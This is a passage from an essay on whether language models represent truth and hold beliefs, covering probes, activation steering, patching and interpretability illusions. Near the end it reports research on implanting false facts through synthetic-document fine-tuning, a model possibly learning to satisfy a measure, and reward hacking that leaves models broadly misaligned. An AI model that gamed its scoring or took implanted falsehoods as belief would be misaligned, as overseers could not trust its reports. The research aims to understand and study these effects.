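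Yetman rejects the third criterion, arguing that accuracy alone doesn't explain success and so a definition of representation needn't mention error. A map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly is as useful as a perfect map to someone who drives only on highways, and someone who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. But the first example works only because the map is wrong about the other streets. It shows that an error can be harmless, but it doesn't show that a state could represent something without being able to be wrong about it.

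### Who is the consumer?

Under consumer semantics, a simple probing experiment does not show that a model represents anything if the researcher's probe is the only thing that reads the direction. Similarly, a forester can tell a tree's age from its rings, although the tree does not use the rings to track its age.

Marks and Tegmark provide stronger evidence. In their experiments, the later layers respond to the direction as they would if it stood for truth, so the model uses it to label statements as true or false. But the researchers chose that task, and Harding's criteria also depend on a task the investigator specifies. On Millikan's theory, the direction represents truth only if training kept it because it had this kind of effect on later layers.

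A defender of truth probes could reply that networks rarely develop organized structure that has no use. The two-weight network gives this some support, because training adjusted its producer only through a consumer that already read the producer's output. A property that takes many layers to compute is therefore unlikely to be a complete accident. But the image network encoded orientation without needing it for its answers.

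*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It starts from the observation that false statements cluster. In a collection of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the next statement better. To isolate this effect, the researchers trained small transformers on pairs of statements, such as one about a country's capital and one about a person's nationality. With probability ρ, both statements were correct; otherwise, the answers were random.

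When there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is lowers the loss on the second answer by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the pairs are true, about 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all are. With 99% true pairs, the model memorized the correct answers within about 1,000 training batches. A linear truth code appeared only after about 7,500 batches, around when the model began to lower its confidence in the correct second answer after a false first statement. As the defender of truth probes would expect, the code appeared when it became useful. It didn't appear when all pairs were true and it could not have been useful.

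But in a simpler version with fixed attention, a truth code emerged even when every training example was true. The network had learned to add the answer it recalled for a subject and subtract the answer in the statement, and to do the same with the subjects. These terms tend to cancel only when the statement is true. If each term has a strength of 1, the squared length of their sum is 0 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. This decodable structure arose before it had any use in distinguishing truth from falsehood, so the defender's reply is at best a good rule of thumb.

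Even where the truth code is useful, consumer semantics may not assign it the content "this statement is true". The consumer in this experiment uses the code to set confidence in the second answer. It succeeds when the code matches the reliability of the whole pair, and the first statement matters only as a sign of that reliability. If a random first answer happens to be correct, the code will indicate "true" and confidence in the second answer will be too high. On Millikan's theory, the state would then be false even though the statement is true, so its content would be closer to "this text gives the usual answers".

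Experiments with the much larger Llama 3 8B fit this reading. The model gave the correct ending of a factual sentence about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations tended to raise the probability after false sentences. But Ravfogel and colleagues added it to all the activations in a layer, so the result doesn't show whether the direction concerned the truth of a particular statement or the reliability of the whole text.

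### Does it matter that the code is linear?

Consumer semantics requires only that a consumer can use a code and that the code follows some mapping rule, so the code need not be linear. Baker and colleagues note that whether a format is usable depends on the decoder. Someone with the key can use an encrypted file, and the rest of the brain can recognize an object from the retina's output, though a linear probe on that output would fail.

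Linearity is still useful evidence, because each unit in a network begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. One unit can therefore read a linear code in one step, whereas reading truth in the example with a and n would take more processing. A linear code also gives a simple mapping rule, in which moving further along the direction always corresponds to the same change in the property.

The fixed-attention network shows why a search for linear codes can miss a state that the network uses. Just after the terms cancel or fail to cancel, truth affects only the length of their sum, and no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones. The next step rescales every vector to a standard length. This enlarges the remaining parts of the shorter vectors more, so the network's next prediction is more confident after a true statement. A linear probe succeeds only after this step,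 when the network has already used the difference in length.

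## What does activation steering prove?

A probe only reads a network's activations, so researchers also change the activations while the network runs and check whether its output changes. They can add a vector, remove a direction or swap in activations from another input, and these operations support different conclusions.

Activation steering adds a vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the vector of activations, v is a direction of length 1 and α sets the size of the change. The experiments on Othello-GPT and on Marks and Tegmark's truth direction included changes of this kind. If the output changes, that shows the altered state can affect it, but the unaltered state may have had no such effect.

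Removing a direction, also called ablation, deletes the part of the activations that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the output gets worse, this suggests that the network needed the unaltered state. If the output stays the same, the network may still have been using that state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component stops working.

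Swapping in activations from another input is known as activation patching. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activations of one component, and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the difference between the two inputs can reach the output through that component. A researcher can also swap only the part along v:

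h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

Here h_A comes from the sentence about the Eiffel Tower and h_B from the one about the Colosseum. The new value along v comes from a real input, which is an advantage over adding a vector of arbitrary size.

### Possible use, present use and selected use

Steering can show that later layers would respond to a certain change in a state, even if the state never changes that way on its own. Similarly, pressing the top key of a piano during a piece that never uses it shows only that the key works. The network currently uses the state only if the state's ordinary variation affects later processing.

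Removing a state can show that an answer depends on it, but showing selected use also requires evidence that training kept the state because of this effect. Similarly, many people's noses hold up their glasses, and the glasses would fall without them, but evolution didn't keep noses for this effect.

### A dormant direction

Even swapping activations can give misleading results. Suppose the activations at some layer are pairs of numbers (a, b). For a certain set of sentences, a is 1 when the sentence is true and −1 when it is false, while b is always 0. Later layers use only b. A probe could read truth perfectly from a, even though the network doesn't use a.

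A researcher now swaps activations from a false sentence, (−1, 0), into a true one, (1, 0), along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The value along v is −1/√2 for the false sentence and 1/√2 for the true one, so the formula gives

(1, 0) − (2/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The swap has changed b from 0 to −1, so the output changes. The direction v correlates with truth because of a and affects the output because of b, although nothing in the network connects the two. Other operations give different results:

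| Operation on (1, 0) | Result | Does b change? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole pair with (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | No |
| Swap along (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | No |
| Swap along (0, 1) | (1, 0) | No |
| Swap along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | Yes |
| Remove (1, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| Remove (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, −0.5) | Yes |

Removing the mixed direction also changes the output, so a removal experiment can mislead too. The best warning sign is that swapping the whole pair has no effect. If the difference between true and false sentences affected the output through this layer, swapping the whole pair should have changed the output at least as reliably as swapping part of it.

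Training on these sentences could not have selected the network's response to b. If the output is y = wb and the target is t, the gradient on w is (y − t) · b, which is zero whenever b is zero. In a large model, b may vary on other inputs, and training may have kept w because of its effect on those inputs. The swap would then use a connection that training selected for some other purpose.

### The dispute over illusions

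Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model was completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that parts of the attention mechanism in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later parts use this signal to pick the other name. The block of ordinary units in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

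To find directions, they used distributed alignment search, which applies gradient descent to look for a direction whose swap changes the output in the intended way. They then swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% eliminates the preference, and a larger one reverses it. They repeated the swap after deleting the part of the direction that the relevant later computation can't read:

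| Activations swapped | Block of ordinary units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unreadable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the effect hardly depends on the unreadable part, and swapping everything works about as well. In the block of ordinary units, most of the effect disappears without the unreadable part, and swapping everything makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The block has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Many directions in the block can therefore correlate with the property and do nothing. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

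They got similar results when making a larger model, GPT-2 XL, replace one fact with another, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Swapping activations along one direction often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's unreadable part. They call these cases "interpretability illusions" because the intervention seems to locate a variable that the model uses but may instead create one.

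Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" because the test of deleting a direction's unreadable part can fail a good direction. Their example is a small network that turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the third activation supplies the whole output. Swapping the third activation from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output to 5. With the unreadable part of that direction deleted, the swap changes the output only to 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify the third activation as an illusion.

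Wu and colleagues also argue that the search in the block of ordinary units failed. The swap made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and a proportional measure can make a tiny effect look large. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference in log-odds halves, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. For the factual examples, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and so is likely to work only for that pair.

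The reply shows that deleting the unreadable part is not a reliable test on its own. It does less to explain why swapping the whole block had no useful effect, or why random weights would contain an effective direction. The whole-block swap may have failed because the block contains two signals that cancel. The example with a and b can also be described this way. If p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2, then both p and q track truth, and the later layers read (p − q)/√2, which is always zero because p and q are equal.

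For consumer semantics, it doesn't matter whether the network ignores one signal or cancels two. Either way, the truth of the sentence made no difference to what the later layers did on these inputs, so it can't explain any success they had. And when the weights are random, training has not selected any use of the direction.

### When any network fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for linear directions in a network's activations. In principle, a researcher could use a more complicated map from the activations to the variables of an algorithm, change one of those variables, and check whether the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's. Causal abstraction is based on this kind of test. It treats a network as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects.

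Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, almost any network counts as implementing any algorithm for its task under this standard. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer can produce every possible output. Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do and select activations that make the network do it.

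Their experiments used a task like the one about Mary and John. With a complicated map, they matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, such a map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy rose much as the model's own did, and it came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

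A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence when the researcher had little freedom in choosing it. Requiring a linear map removes much of that freedom but not all, since the misleading direction (1, 1)/√2 is also linear.

### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used steering to make LLaMA-7B and models fine-tuned from it more truthful. Their questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 chosen because some people answer them falsely out of misconceptions. For each attention head, one of the parallel parts of the attention mechanism, they trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. The probes for many heads did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.

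They then intervened on the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the main setting. For every token the model generated, they added ασθ to each head's output, where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the strength. The LLaMA-7B results below compare different directions, each at its best strength. The main score multiplies the share of answers that were true by the share that were informative, so a model can't score well by declining to answer.

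| Direction added | True and informative | Multiple-choice accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 25.7% | 2.16 |
| Random | 31.2% | 25.8% | 2.19 |
| Probe's direction | 34.8% | 27.0% | 2.21 |
| Difference of averages | 42.3% | 28.8% | 2.41 |

For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The random-direction control shows that the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance. As in most of Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the difference of averages worked better than the probe's direction.

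It is less clear that the direction represents truth. LLaMA answered "I have no comment" more often as Li and colleagues increased the steering strength, so the steering may have partly increased caution. TruthfulQA also rewards scepticism about popular claims, which is not the same as truth. The same directions improved results on other question sets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on real search queries and from 35.7% to 40.2% on exam-style questions. Those questions were not chosen for their popular misconceptions, so the improvement is some evidence that scepticism is not the whole explanation.

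The experiment shows that these directions can make answers more truthful. Because it did not test what happens when the directions are removed, it does not show that LLaMA was using them when it answered without intervention. The researchers do not claim to understand the mechanism.

### Unreliable effects and side effects

Averages can also hide steering that works in the wrong direction. If a vector raises a score by 3 points on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average is still a gain of 1.5 points. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely in size between inputs and was often the opposite of the intended one.

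Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between examples with and without the behavior pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two kinds of example well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model encodes the behavior.

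A steering vector can have opposite effects on different inputs and still have the proposed content. In Othello-GPT, for example, the content "this disc is mine" predicts opposite effects on the same move in different positions. But if a vector stands for agreeing with the user, it should not make a model disagree on a large share of inputs.

Both studies also found that different prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This is possible because a vector only needs some component along a direction that later layers read. If those layers read only the first of three activations, adding (1, 1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 0, 1), although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.5. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify the direction that the network itself uses.

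The additional components may affect something else. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes earlier findings that steering one behavior can alter others, particularly safety-related ones. Making the vectors perpendicular did not eliminate the interference, and the similarity between vectors predicted the outcome poorly. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that steering at a given strength can preserve a model's performance on chosen tests while damaging abilities those tests don't cover. Researchers who check only the intended behavior may therefore mistake a broad disturbance for control over a single content.

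### Outside Normal conditions

Steering with a large vector can show that a direction affects a model's behavior, but not what that direction represented before the intervention. Similarly, if a surgeon stimulates part of a patient's brain and the patient's arm moves, the movement shows that this part has some connection to the arm, but not what its activity meant before. In the main setting of inference-time intervention, the steering strength α was 15, so each selected head's output moved 15 standard deviations along the steering direction, far beyond its usual range. The relative change in the residual stream was smaller because other components also write to it.

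Millikan's Normal conditions can be rare, so an unusual activation isn't automatically outside them. But the later layers learned to respond to the activations that arose in training. If a steering vector produces activations unlike any of these, the later layers' response may be a by-product that was never tested during training.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions produce activations outside the natural range. Many conclusions are unaffected if the unnatural part makes no difference to later layers, but in other cases it can activate what they call a hidden pathway. They built a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to inputs from B. The network then classified all of them as A, as intended,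 but for one of the two inputs in the example, it did so only because of a unit that no natural input activates.

Smaller vectors reduce this risk but don't remove it, because natural activations may lie along a curve. Suppose they all lie on a circle of radius 1. Moving halfway from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in a straight line gives (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre and so isn't a natural activation. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows the curve instead. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a method that learns the shape of the curve from the data.

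### Tests that would strengthen the claim

One improvement is to compare the size of an intervention with the natural variation in the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this while studying how the model Gemma 3 reports its confidence in an answer. The interventions kept the activations within their natural range. They shifted the activations by similar amounts at two adjacent token positions, but changed the reported confidence much more at the first. A general disturbance would not explain this difference. The study also combined five techniques, including steering, swapping, adding noise and blocking attention. A hidden pathway at the first position remains possible, but it would have to produce the same result under several quite different interventions.

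The effect of an intervention should also fit the content that the state is said to represent. Yetman points out that someone could use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk without using the information on it. Likewise, a network's output may depend on a state for reasons unrelated to that state's supposed content. If a direction stands for the truth of a sentence, steering along it should change the model's judgement of that sentence without affecting the model's tone, willingness to answer or judgements of unrelated sentences. The interventions on Othello-GPT did well by this standard, because the model's predicted moves closely matched the legal moves on the altered board.

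Testing a direction on several tasks helps to distinguish a representation of some content from a trigger for a particular response. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an internal representation of truth as a tag that a model combines with other information to produce its output. A direction that only makes a model print "TRUE" would not be such a tag. Changing the tag for "the shop is open" should affect a yes-or-no answer, advice about where to buy milk and a plan for the afternoon, and the effects should differ because each task combines the tag with different information.

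Removal and addition are more informative together. If removing a direction makes the model worse at distinguishing true sentences from false ones, and restoring a natural value repairs its answers, both results are evidence that the network uses the direction. Researchers should also swap all the activations at that location, because removing the mixed direction and swapping along it both gave misleading results in the example with a and b.

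These tests concern present use. Evidence of selected use has to come from training, for example from checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages. At each checkpoint, a researcher could measure whether the state carries the information, whether later layers respond to its natural variation, and whether removing it raises the training loss. If the state grew stronger while removing it raised the loss, this would suggest training strengthened it because of its use. If the state reached full strength before any later layer responded to it, its origin needs another explanation, though training could still have kept it because later layers came to use it.

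Checkpoints alone can't show whether training selected a state for tracking truth or for tracking familiar wording, because both may have helped lower the loss throughout training. Researchers could train two small networks from the same starting weights, one on data where only truth helps predict the next token and the other on data where only familiarity does. The researchers could then compare how the state and the layers that read it develop in each network, and check which pattern a larger model's checkpoints resemble.

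## What turns a represented content into a belief?

If a prompt states "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", a capable language model answers "blue" to a question about Anna and "red" to a question about the cup. It has to represent both colours to do this, but it doesn't have to believe that the cup is blue. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that one part of the activations, the slot, contains a colour, and another selects whether the answer draws on Anna's view or on reality. They located the slot for one kind of question, then swapped its contents into runs with the other kind. In three models, according to Steele's online summary of the paper, this moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way to the swapped-in colour. The models therefore encode "blue" in much the same way whether the cup is blue or Anna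 only believes it is.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) had similarly found that many individual attention heads mainly encoded the true state of a situation, while others also encoded a character's view of it. A model can also represent what a prompt asserts, what happens in a novel or what most people think, so a belief must require more than represented content.

### The consumers of a belief

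On Millikan's theory, whether a represented content is a belief depends on what uses the state. A belief, such as the one about the umbrella in the closet, can guide many inferences and actions, which succeed as designed only if it is true. A mechanism that predicts what Anna will say about the cup succeeds if "blue" matches her opinion, even though the cup is red, so it uses a representation of Anna's opinion. A mechanism that helps a user find the cup needs the cup's real colour.

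It is not obvious which parts of a language model depend on a state being true. After pre-training, the output step is a poor candidate because its success depends on matching text, not truth. Later layers that combine facts are more promising. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model could first compute "France" and then use it to find "Paris". When training rewards correct answers, the second step succeeds as designed only if the first was right. Written reasoning and tool use add more consumers. For example, an agent that represents a file as existing may edit it instead of creating it, and the edit fails if the file isn't there.

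None of these consumers works only with beliefs. The layers that help repair a program also help continue a story about a flat Earth. For these layers to work properly, a state may have to be true in the first case but only fit the plot in the second.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein start with a candidate state and a decoder for it, such as a probe, and ask what would make the state belief-like. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human belief don't work on it. One such way is to ask a person for the probability x that a claim is true, then pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. The person earns the most on average by announcing the probability they really believe, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not want it.

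Herrmann and Levinstein's first standard is accuracy, which requires the decoded answers to be mostly right on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer. People ascribe beliefs partly to explain success, and true beliefs explain it better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since misleading data could give a sensible learner many false beliefs. They rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a reader of most of the internet ought to believe. Accuracy alone is not enough because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. The probes that failed on negated sentences had met this standard.

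Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1, a paraphrase about 0.9, and "Paris is in France and Proust was French" no more than 0.9. Without some coherence, there would be no answer to what the model believes about Paris. Researchers can apply this standard without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But any consistent picture satisfies the standard, including that of a carefully plotted novel.

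A representation has uniformity if the same decoder works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. This standard is practical, since researchers want to read a model's beliefs about questions they can't answer themselves and so need a decoder that carries over to new subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of truth. Uniformity is also weak evidence of what is being represented, since a direction that tracks formal wording could work equally well in every subject.

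The last standard is use, which requires the model to use the state as a belief when it computes its output. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and it now recommends the newspaper, they have some evidence of use. But an effect on the output is not enough, since a state that only controls tone has one too. It is also hard to say in advance how a model should use a belief, because true beliefs help both a model that is trying to inform people and one that is trying to deceive them, but affect their outputs in opposite ways.

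### Two meanings of "use"

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard concerns how a model currently uses an internal state. A decoder suggests what the state is about, and an intervention then tests whether the model uses it accordingly. In Millikan's theory, the state's use must have been selected for, and that use also determines what the state is about.

Herrmann and Levinstein's account and Millikan's theory can disagree about what a representation's content is. In the small transformers trained on pairs of statements, the truth direction affects the next answer, which is evidence of use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, with truth as the content. On Millikan's theory, the content is closer to "this text gives the usual answers".

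They can also differ on whether there is a belief at all. If further training stopped later layers from reading a state, the state would fail the standard of use, although it could keep the function of guiding those layers. They also differ on accuracy. Millikan's theory allows for a system whose beliefs about some subject are mostly wrong, just as most of the beavers' alarms can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein want a test that people can apply to a model, so it makes sense for them to begin with true beliefs. A defender of consumer semantics can accept their four standards as evidence of belief without accepting them as a definition.

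Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on diverse subjects produced directions that were consistent across those subjects. They found the results for single heads particularly encouraging, and concluded that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

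The evidence here is stronger for accuracy than for uniformity or use, because of the earlier doubts about probes trained on mixed data and about steering.

### From belief to action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's choices fit the information inside it. The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 text grid, moving one cell at a time. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, both at the end of the prompt and at the end of its written reasoning. They also estimated from the agent's choices how much it valued each situation.

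The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the agent took, both calculated from the probes' estimate of the situation. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the agent is in cell A and 0.2 that it is in cell B. Moving right is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, while moving up is worth 1 from A and 3 from B. Moving right then has an expected value of 1.6 and moving up 1.4, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.2.

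When the researchers forced the agent to choose before any reasoning, the average gap was 0.467. After reasoning it was 0.268, so the agent's choices fit the decoded information better, even though the probes had become worse at reading the situation. In situations outside their training data, the probes placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. One explanation is that the model had the information from the start and needed the reasoning to apply it.

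This is less certain because the estimate of what the agent values predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions. Okcu and colleagues fitted the estimate separately for each condition, so some of the change in the gap may come from a better estimate rather than better use of beliefs.

The model's answers to direct questions showed a similar separation. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the direction it had chosen was blocked. The researchers also tracked which action the model preferred as it reasoned. Its preference changed 682 times, and the correctness of its answers about the current situation changed in only 14 of those cases.

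When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's written reasoning with part of the reasoning from a different decision, the model gave that decision's action an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and its original choice only 0.13 to 0.17. Steering the activations near the end of the reasoning toward a target action worked 3.6% of the time, the same rate as steering in a random direction. These interventions targeted the choice of action, not the agent's position, so they don't show that the position states have no effect on its actions. But they suggest that the system that chooses actions relies heavily on the written text. If so, the vehicle of a belief that guides this agent may sometimes be a sentence it has written, and not only a pattern of activations.

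### The same answer with different weight

Beliefs also affect how a thinker responds to new evidence. Someone who has seen 1 head in 2 tosses of a coin and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both expect a head with a probability of 0.5, but the next toss should move the first person much further. For an observer who starts with no view about the coin's bias, k heads in n tosses give

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

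One more head raises the first estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, and the second only to about 0.51.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the belief's content and the number of new tosses it is worth its weight. They gave nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin in several forms, then added the same new tosses and observed how the answers changed. The weight is

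w = m · a/S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the later answer follows the old evidence, and S is how strongly it follows the new. For the ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so a/S is 4 and w is 16 × 4 = 64.

The nine models weighted 64 old tosses as if they were 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed every outcome, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When some of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts, and the weight rose to between 58 and 67. Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep an answer without the evidence behind it and recompute the answer's weight from the text each time.

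Even the content depended on the question. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next coin toss followed a list of 64 outcomes with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it exactly, but barely changed with a rate stated in the prompt (slope 0.01). Its estimate of the number of heads in 100 further tosses followed the stated rate and barely changed with the list (slope 0.02). An ideal observer would use a single belief to answer both questions, but here each kind of evidence reached only one consumer.

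The study also shows why changing a model's answer is not the same as giving it a belief. Steering made Llama-3.1-8B answer as if it had seen a different list of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of this effect remained, compared with 42% of the effect of a real list. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered answer in place, so the new evidence removed the effect, not the extra text. But in a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, the steered answer lasted at least as well as a natural one in the main comparison, with 40% remaining against 29%. All these beliefs came from the prompt, and facts learned in training may behave differently.

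Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied facts of that kind. A model might strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" without rejecting "Oslo is in Sweden", which makes its belief less secure than the probability alone suggests. They define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

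The stability of a statement P is the fraction of the other statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which Pr(P | x) stays above the belief threshold t. If the model doesn't reject 200 other statements and Pr(P | x) stays above t for 176 of them, P's stability is 0.88. Pr(P | x) was estimated by probing the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P".

Across 12 models, the median stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of model and subject combinations. Stability therefore measures something about how beliefs support one another. However, a probe's reading of "Given x, P" may differ from what the model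 would infer if it learned x.

### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also add a false fact to a model and see whether it functions as a belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false facts, one of which was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The study compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B: stating the fact in a prompt, editing selected weights, and synthetic document fine-tuning. The last method trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that presented the fact as true.

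To test whether the fact guided inference, they asked for outputs such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Prompting and synthetic documents both affected the answers, while editing mostly did not. To test robustness, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Only the facts from synthetic documents usually survived these challenges. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had little effect on those facts.

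Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the prompted facts as true, even though the model abandoned many of them under pressure. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes, on a smaller model, to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements in general. These probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. The researchers note that a probe's success doesn't prove the model disbelieves a falsehood, because the probe may be detecting the unusual style of the synthetic documents.

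Implanted facts are an awkward case for consumer semantics. Fine-tuning on documents that gave 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes kept the new state because it helped predict those documents, so it fulfilled its function whenever it helped predict them, even if the temperature was wrong. But the mechanisms that write code for ovens got their functions from earlier training, and they may need the real temperature to succeed. If the new state feeds into those mechanisms, it can derive a function from them, as new beliefs normally do, and it is then a false belief about baking. If it only helps the model write more documents of the same kind, it represents the temperature given in such documents.

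A person can sincerely believe something and still drop it on hearing that experts disagree, so the tests of inference bear on belief more directly than the tests of robustness.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a single model that would believe whatever fact appeared in a special part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new facts without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. It was easier to talk out of these facts than models trained separately on each one.

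The researchers wanted the model to treat the fact as knowledge, not just play the part of a model that believes it. To check, they used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words, and counted words like "false" and "wrong". These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but not when the trained model did. This is evidence that the trained model was not rejecting the fact internally while going along with it. It doesn't rule out role-play, since a novelist absorbed in a story need not keep thinking that the story is false. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They acknowledge that this makes a high score harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to satisfy the measure.

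A belief might also affect what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The models then spoke favorably of it. Next, the researchers trained them on tasks they could cheat at. Models that learn to cheat can become broadly misaligned, and earlier work had prevented this by telling the model during the training that cheating was acceptable. Training on the documents beforehand did not prevent the misalignment. It changed what the models said about reward hacking, but did not have the intended effect on what they learned from doing it. The result is less clear as evidence about factual belief, because "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement and not a factual claim like one about the temperature of an oven.

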